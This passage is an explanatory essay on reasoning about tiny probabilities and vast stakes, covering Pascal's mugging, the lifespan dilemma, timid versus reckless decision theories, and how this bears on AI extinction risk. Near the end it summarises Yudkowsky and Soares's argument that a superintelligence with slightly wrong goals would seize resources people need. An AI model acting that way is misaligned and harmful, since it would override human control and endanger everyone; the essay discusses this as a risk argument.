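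Bostrom is more careful than the button case suggests. He writes that "one might" argue for such a comparison, and he calls putting existential risk first a rule of thumb, because there are other moral goals. He adds that saving a billion people would itself raise or lower the risk of extinction, so a real choice would not separate the two effects as the buttons do. But he thinks this indirect effect would almost certainly matter more than the billion lives, which is close to what Torres finds objectionable.

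The comparison with dust specks is less convincing. The future people in Bostrom's sum stand to gain whole lives, so someone who refuses to add up trivial harms can still count those lives. A supporter of limited aggregation could better object that pressing the second button barely changes each possible person's chance of existing, while pressing the first saves people from certain death.

If only living people count, the second button would have to cut the risk by 12.5 percentage points to match saving a billion lives. If 10^16 future lives also count, a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point is enough. Yudkowsky's rules against harmful means don't forbid pressing the second button, because doing so leaves a billion people to die but doesn't involve stealing or killing.

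## Tiny probabilities and the case for AI risk

If 10^16 future lives can make a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point decisive, a large enough number of lives can make a much smaller probability decisive. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* gives an extreme case. A stranger claims to have magic powers from outside the simulation we live in, and threatens to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he gets five dollars. 3^^^^3 has one more arrow than the number of dust specks in the dust speck thought experiment, and is far larger.

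The stranger is almost certainly lying. Yudkowsky uses Solomonoff induction to work out how certain a careful reasoner should be. This is a formal version of the principle that simpler explanations are more likely. It measures a hypothesis's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the probability. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits starts with a probability of about one in a million.

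But a short program can produce an enormous number. Suppose the stranger's story takes 1,000 bits to describe, and each larger threat in the table takes another 100, which is a generous allowance.

| Threatened deaths | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 10^−301 | 10^−291 |
| A googol, or 10^100 | 10^−331 | 10^−231 |
| A googolplex, or 10^(10^100) | 10^−361 | 10^(10^100 − 361) |

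If the probability that the stranger will carry out the threat is 10^-361, a threat to kill a googol (10^100) people still gives a negligible expected number of deaths. A googolplex is 10 to the power of a googol. If the stranger threatens to kill that many people, multiplying by the probability only subtracts 361 from the exponent, so the expected number of deaths remains enormous. Someone who decides by multiplying probabilities by lives should therefore hand over the five dollars, and should do so again if the stranger returns tomorrow.

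In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky complains that the stakes in Bostrom's dialogue are too small to cause this problem. Bostrom's mugger offers a quintillion (10^18) days of happiness, and Yudkowsky is willing to say that the chance of a random stranger having such powers is less than one in 10^18.

Some readers replied that the stranger might just as well kill everyone because he *was* paid, so the two possibilities cancel out. But they cancel only if they are equally likely. If people carry out their threats even slightly more often than they do the reverse, the difference multiplied by 3^^^^3 is still enormous. Another reader pointed out that someone who pays can soon be exploited by anybody who names a large number. That is a good practical reason to refuse, but it won't persuade a strict multiplier, to whom a lifetime of robberies matters much less than a tiny chance of saving 3^^^^3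 people.

The problem doesn't even require a mugger. If *V*ₙ is the value at stake in a hypothesis that takes *n* bits, and there is one hypothesis of each length, the expected value of an action is roughly

*V*₁/2 + *V*₂/4 + *V*₃/8 + …

If *V*ₙ grew only as fast as 3ⁿ, the terms would be 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and so on, and the sum would grow without limit. The values in Yudkowsky's example grow far faster. The agent therefore has no finite totals to compare and cannot use the rule to make any decision.

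### The Lifespan Dilemma

Yudkowsky's *The Lifespan Dilemma* (2009) describes a case that he found harder than torture and dust specks. Someone has an 80% chance of living for 10^(10^10) years and a 20% chance of dying within the hour. A salesman offers to increase the lifespan to 10^(10^(10^10)) years in exchange for multiplying the chance of survival by 0.999999, which lowers it to 79.99992%.

Valuing each extra year less than the last doesn't necessarily justify refusing the deal. Even for someone who values a lifespan by its logarithm, the value rises from 10 billion to 10^(10^10). So the customer accepts, and then keeps accepting the same deal. After about 2.3 billion trades, they have one chance in 10^1000 of living for an unimaginably long time, and will otherwise die within the hour.

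In Cowen's game with the Earth, each round had a 49% chance of destroying everything, so stopping after one round seemed reasonable. In the lifespan trades, each trade lowers the chance of survival by less than one in a million. Anyone who dislikes the end result must still refuse a particular trade, and the salesman then offers those who refuse a better one, in which the lifespan grows faster and the chance of survival falls by only one part in ten billion.

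Yudkowsky admits that this confuses him, and that his intuitions get stranger the more he questions them. He credits the argument to Wei Dai, who had proposed it as a reason to reject utility functions with no upper limit. One reader suggested refusing some arbitrary step, because human motives are inconsistent. Another wondered whether Yudkowsky had noticed how foolish scope insensitivity was and then jumped to the opposite extreme of never discounting anything.

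The second reader has a point. The bird surveys are evidence that people respond too little to numbers, but not that value can grow without limit. Scope neglect may well explain some of the reluctance to trade, since nobody can picture even the first lifespan. But a person who corrects for it completely will keep accepting trades and almost certainly die within an hour.

### Hanson's penalty

Hanson proposed changing the probabilities instead of the values. If 3^^^3 people exist, only a handful of them can have sole power over what happens to all the rest. A randomly chosen person therefore has a chance of roughly 1 in 3^^^3 of being in that position. More generally, the chance of being able to decide the fate of *N* people is proportional to 1/*N*, and

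*N* × 1/*N* = 1,

so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. Yudkowsky calls this a "leverage penalty".

*Pascal's Muggle* illustrates a problem with assigning tiny probabilities to claims that one person can affect a vast number of others. A mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers, but his victim still refuses to believe that paying him five dollars will save a googolplex people. Overcoming such long odds would take about a googol bits of evidence, and human eyes deliver perhaps a million bits a second. Later, a physicist finds simple equations that fit every observation of dark energy, but the same person rejects them because they imply that humanity could have a googolplex descendants, which would give people alive today too much influence.

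This may be too pessimistic. Suppose the sky is a billion times more likely to open if the mugger is honest than if he isn't. Seeing it open then raises the chance that he is honest from 1/*N* to a billion/*N*, and paying him saves a billion lives in expectation. The victim responds to the evidence, but pays while still almost certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky finds this reasoning suspiciously clever. If he saw the sky open, he would conclude that his original probability had been a mistake and start listening. He concedes that this is logically incoherent, but thinks a mind with limited computing power sometimes has to reason this way.

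He also wants to keep the complexity penalty, because without it the sum over larger and larger promises would still have no limit. He calls the combination his best idea so far and describes the problem as wide open.

The penalty weakens the case for preventing extinction much less. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support 10^80 centuries of life, and that about 100 billion humans will have lived before advanced AI determines its future. The prior probability of being one of those humans is about 10^−68. Overcoming that prior takes only 226 bits of evidence, and anyone who looks around an ordinary room on Earth receives far more than that.

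This is a good answer to someone who thinks that nobody could live at such an important time, but looking around a room is no evidence that a particular charity will succeed. Yudkowsky replies that most of the improbability lies in being an early human at all, and that being one of the 10,000 or so who matter most to the outcome is a comparatively small further step. That step is still a factor of ten million, and a donor needs evidence about the charity to overcome that improbability.

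### Timid and reckless theories

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to weigh such probabilities against such values has some unwelcome implication. In their example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to multiply the years by ten in exchange for cutting the probability of getting them by 0.1%, and makes the same offer 50,000 times. The person accepts every time, is left with about one chance in 5 × 10^21 of living 10^50,000 years, and dies that night.

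Any way of ranking such tickets must have at least one of three properties:

- A *reckless* theory will give up any certain good, however large, for an arbitrarily small chance of something big enough.
- A *timid* theory will sometimes refuse a slightly smaller chance of a prize, however much larger the prize becomes.
- A *non-transitive* theory can rank each ticket above the one before and still not rank the last above the first.

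Multiplying probability by value is reckless if value has no upper limit, because a large enough payoff can then justify a gamble at any probability above zero. Buchak's theory, which allows for more caution about risk, is also reckless in this sense unless utility has an upper limit. An ordinary multiplier would give up one certain rescue for a 1 in 10^10 chance of saving more than 10^10 lives. A cautious chooser who squares probabilities would require more than 10^20 lives, but a Pascal's mugger could promise that many.

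A ceiling on value makes a theory timid. It gives a reason to refuse the mugger, because if no outcome can be worth more than 10^20 lives, a 10^−301 chance of any outcome is worth almost nothing. But Beckstead and Thomas object that the value of helping people would then depend on events that have nothing to do with them. If enough wonderful things had happened long ago in distant galaxies, the universe's value would already be near the ceiling, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would hardly matter.

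They have another argument against timid theories in general. Suppose a raffle offers a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people and, according to a timid theory, no number of lives could make up for reducing that chance to 9.9%. Changing the prize to a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 0.1% chance of saving 999 is surely an improvement. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller. After 1,000 changes, the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people and otherwise saves nobody. If each change was an improvement, the final raffle is better than the original, which contradicts the timid theory.

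A third repair is to ignore any probability below some cutoff, an idea that goes back to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. The difficulty is deciding what counts as one outcome. Ten more years of life might have a probability of one half, but each exact way of spending those years is very improbable, so a person who describes the future in enough detail will ignore all of it. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a version that ignores only the most extreme results at either end of the range, except to break ties. This version doesn't depend on how finely outcomes are described, but it is still timid.

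Cutoffs are also risky when many people apply them separately. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* takes its main example from aviation, where the risk that an engine failure will cause a fatal crash is at most about one in a million per flight. A pilot who ignored risks that small would skip engine failure training. Over ten million flights, a risk of one in a million means ten crashes on average.

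Reckless theories have problems of their own. Suppose a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, saving 2 people if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. The expected number of lives saved is infinite, although every possible result is finite. Someone who multiplies would trade any result for another game, so the game seems better than any of its possible results. Beckstead and Thomas also argue that reckless theories prefer even the tiniest chance of an infinite reward to any finite good, as in Pascal's original wager about God. If people handle doubts about ethics by taking expected values, giving any credence to a reckless theory makes them reckless too.

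The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). His main case is a choice between saving one person from malaria and funding speculative physics research that has a tiny chance of allowing an astronomical number of blissful lives in the far future. He argues that opponents of funding the research must accept that their choice could depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt, so they might have to consult an Egyptologist before donating. In some cases they would even prefer the safe option before learning about the past, while knowing that whatever they learned would make them prefer the long shot.

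That last result is very hard to defend, which makes following the sums seem less foolish than it does in the mugging. But Wilkinson's argument is about how to act on a tiny probability once a person has one. It gives no reason to think that a donation to an AI charity has a 10^−20 chance of saving the future rather than no effect, or a bad one.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

Karnofsky concentrated on how people arrive at such estimates. In an August 2011 post on GiveWell's blog, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*, he argued that someone who hears that a charity saves a life for a few cents should combine this figure with what they already know about how much good charities usually do. The less reliable the figure, the less it should change their mind.

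Suppose that before seeing an estimate, a donor thinks a project's value follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the estimate is *X* and its error is also normal, with standard error *s*, the donor's adjusted expectation is

*X* / (1 + *s*²).

| Estimate | Standard error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
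| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 990 |

In the first three rows, the error is as large as the estimate, and a larger claim is worth less. This answers the mugger, because his claim is enormous and he offers nothing to make it more precise. In the last two rows, good evidence can still establish a large value.

But much of this result comes from assuming a bell curve. A donor who starts with this normal distribution puts the chance of finding a project worth more than 10 at about 1 in 10^23, and nobody knows enough about charities to be that confident. Suppose instead that one project in 10,000 is worth 1,000, and the rest follow the bell curve. An estimate of 1,000 with a standard error of 1,000 is then about 1.6 times as likely for one of the rare projects as for an ordinary one, which raises the chance of having found one to about 1 in 6,000. The adjusted value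 is about 0.17, which is still a tiny fraction of the original estimate but 170 times as high as the bell curve alone would give.

People should still discount unreliable estimates, but the formula alone doesn't determine by how much. For a risk without precedent, the size of the discount depends mostly on how common they think enormous opportunities are, and they have almost no record on which to base that judgment.

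### "If there's even a chance"

In May 2012 Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend Yudkowsky's employer. He argued that an AI designed to maximise a supposedly friendly goal would be extremely dangerous. He also thought the institute had neglected "tool" AI, which would offer people information and options, as Google Maps does, without acting on its own. He considered the institute's picture of the future much too specific to be likely, and saw little evidence in its record that it could carry out its plans. Separately, he rejected the argument that people should donate anyway if the institute had any chance of succeeding.

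Yudkowsky answered in June that tool AI was neither as simple nor as safe as it sounded, since people can't easily check a plan made by something much smarter than they are. In July Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, accepted much of the criticism of how it was run and described what it had improved. Companies now sell AI agents that act for their users, so the distinction between tools and agents has not been much of a safeguard. Karnofsky's doubts about whether the institute's own work would help were harder to answer.

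The transcript of their January 2014 discussion, *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), is the best record of how far the three men disagreed. Karnofsky recalled that when he explained his doubts to the institute's supporters, some replied "yeah, but if there's even a chance…" and others told him to read Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. That paper doesn't address whether a cause is neglected, so Karnofsky thought it absurd to conclude from it that the cause must be the best one to fund. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that if existential risk received enough money, the next donation should go to something like malaria nets.

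They also agreed that ignorance doesn't justify a minimum probability. Karnofsky complained about people who have no idea whether something will happen and conclude that they must give it at least one chance in a thousand. Yudkowsky had tried to explain what was wrong with that reasoning, and had asked at least one supporter to stop arguing from low probabilities.

Some supporters clearly did make these arguments. Muehlhauser found a comment from someone who had donated because of Salamon's 2009 calculation. But that calculation used a 7% risk and counted only people alive at the time. Yudkowsky said he didn't regard AI as a tail risk and put the probability above 50%, while Karnofsky thought advanced AI was overwhelmingly likely to turn out well. When Yudkowsky asked whether their different views of AI might explain the whole disagreement, Karnofsky said it was possible.

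Karnofsky still wouldn't let a speculative argument outweigh a more solid one just because it contained a bigger number. He preferred to give different views of the world something closer to equal weight. Yudkowsky objected with an imaginary lottery ticket that pays its buyer $1 but has one chance in 100,000 of costing somebody else $1 million. Each ticket does $10 of harm on average, and people who give too little weight to small probabilities will all buy one. Karnofsky replied that he treats well-established probabilities differently from guesses. That answers the lottery objection, since everybody knows the lottery's odds, but leaves open how much weight a guess about AI should get.

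Karnofsky later changed his mind about AI. By 2016 he had made its risks a priority at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell. He did so largely because discussions with AI researchers had convinced him that the danger was more plausible than he had thought.

The argument about zeros reached a wider audience in 2015, when the journalist Dylan Matthews criticised effective altruists' interest in AI. Matthews wrote that nobody could tell whether a $1,000 donation would cut the risk of extinction by 10^−17 or by 10^−66. With 10^52 future lives at stake, the first reduction would save 10^35 lives in expectation and the second practically none.

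Scott Alexander's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) replies that nobody should ever use a probability like 10^−66. To illustrate how small it is, Alexander imagines that, the day after Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders tie in a presidential election, a tornado carries off a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI. A meteorite then hits the researcher, terrorists blow up the building he lands on, and he turns out to have won the lottery twice in a row. Alexander estimates the chance of all this at about 10^−65, ten times the probability Matthews was willing to assign to a donation making a difference.

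Alexander is right that people often choose such numbers without any feeling for their size. But the calculation depends on the chance that a donation will help minus the chance that it will do harm, for instance by drawing attention to a dangerous technology. Two chances close to one in a billion can differ by 10^−17 or by 10^−66, and the difference can be negative. So even if 10^−66 would be an absurd probability for an event, it may not be an absurd estimate of a net effect.

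Alexander also writes that the AI risk movement generally accepts that such arguments are shaky, and rarely uses them. He gave less than a third of his donations to causes related to existential risk, and admitted that he could justify this only as a way of staying sane.

### When the stated risk is large

In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), Yudkowsky writes that anyone who plans their life around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff will almost certainly fail, unless they have underestimated the chance. His example comes from the early days of nuclear physics, when Leo Szilard wanted Enrico Fermi to take the possibility of a chain reaction seriously. Fermi called it remote, and when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by that, he said ten percent. Rabi answered that ten percent isn't remote if it means that we may die of it.

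People worried about AI now usually make Rabi's point. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* observes that they tend to put the risk at figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%. A LessWrong comment titled *PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS* makes the same distinction. In that discussion, however, a critic of the institute remarks that an audience may not believe a speaker's 50% and still pay. This is a fair warning, because a speaker can sincerely believe that the risk is large while the size of the stakes persuades listeners who think the probability is tiny.

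*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at almost everything) with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. They say developers grow these systems through training without understanding the result, and can't choose what the systems will end up wanting. A superintelligence with slightly wrong goals, they argue, would have the ability and a reason to take resources that people need to live. They want governments to stop the work worldwide. Readers can dispute several steps of this argument, but none of the steps involves multiplying a small probability by a vast future.

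Few other people are so sure. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 about outcomes as bad as human extinction. Depending on the question's wording, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, and 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, estimated 10% to 20% in December 2024. In September 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which may include disasters short of extinction.

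These numbers are not very reliable. The researchers' median estimate was 5% for AI causing extinction in any way, but 10% for AI causing extinction specifically because people lose control of it. The second is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different researchers answered the two questions, but they were assigned at random, so the medians should not differ in this direction if the researchers had stable estimates.

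Forecasters with good records on other subjects have given much lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% among specialists. The same forecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. They underestimated how fast AI would advance, which is a reason to trust their extinction estimate less, though it doesn't prove that the estimate was too low.

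Even a 0.38% probability is far larger than those in Pascal's mugging. It amounts to about 30 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive today, if the catastrophe comes in their lifetimes. Most objections to counting future lives also don't apply to a risk of several percent to living people.

| Objection | Against a 5% risk to people now alive |
|---|---|
| Creating people isn't as good as saving them | Doesn't apply |
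| Later lives should count for less | Matters little if the danger is decades away |
| Small harms to many shouldn't outweigh a large harm to one | Doesn't apply, because everybody stands to lose their life |
| People should ignore tiny probabilities | 5% is above any sensible cutoff |
| The estimate is unreliable | Still applies |
| The proposed remedy may not work | Still applies |

Caution also starts to favour prevention. Buchak's cautious chooser, who squares probabilities, gives little weight to a small chance of an enormous future. But suppose that everyone alive has a 95% chance of surviving, and a safety programme would raise it to 96%. Someone who simply multiplies probabilities by lives values the programme at 80 million lives. The cautious chooser values it at 0.96² − 0.95² = 1.91% of 8 billion, or about 153 million.

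Any one donation would still have only a small effect. If that programme cost $10 billion, a gift of $1,000 would pay for a ten-millionth of it and lower the risk by one in a billion. Multiplied by 8 billion people, that is an expected eight lives saved. Ten million such gifts would together lower the risk by a percentage point, which makes this small probability different from the mugger's. A probability cutoff applied to each gift separately would rule out all of them, even if everybody agreed that the whole programme was worth funding.

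At $5,000 per life saved, spending $10 billion on malaria nets would save 2 million people. The safety programme does better if it lowers the risk by more than 0.025 percentage points. Whether it would lower the risk that much depends on AI research, politics and the people running the programme, not on the size of the galaxy or the theory of tiny probabilities.

Counting only living people also makes delay harder to justify. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, postponing it by a year would mean 30 million more deaths, so the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points to be worthwhile. A pause could easily do that if the risk is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, but no pause could if the total risk is 0.38%.

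Even if a risk is large, a particular organisation may not be reducing it. In 2012 the Singularity Institute sought donations for research on how to build a friendly AI. In January 2024 the organisation, by then renamed MIRI, announced that such research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that it would concentrate on persuading governments and the public that advanced AI development should stop. Someone who donated in 2012 because AI was dangerous may have been right about the danger, but the donation may have done very little to reduce it.
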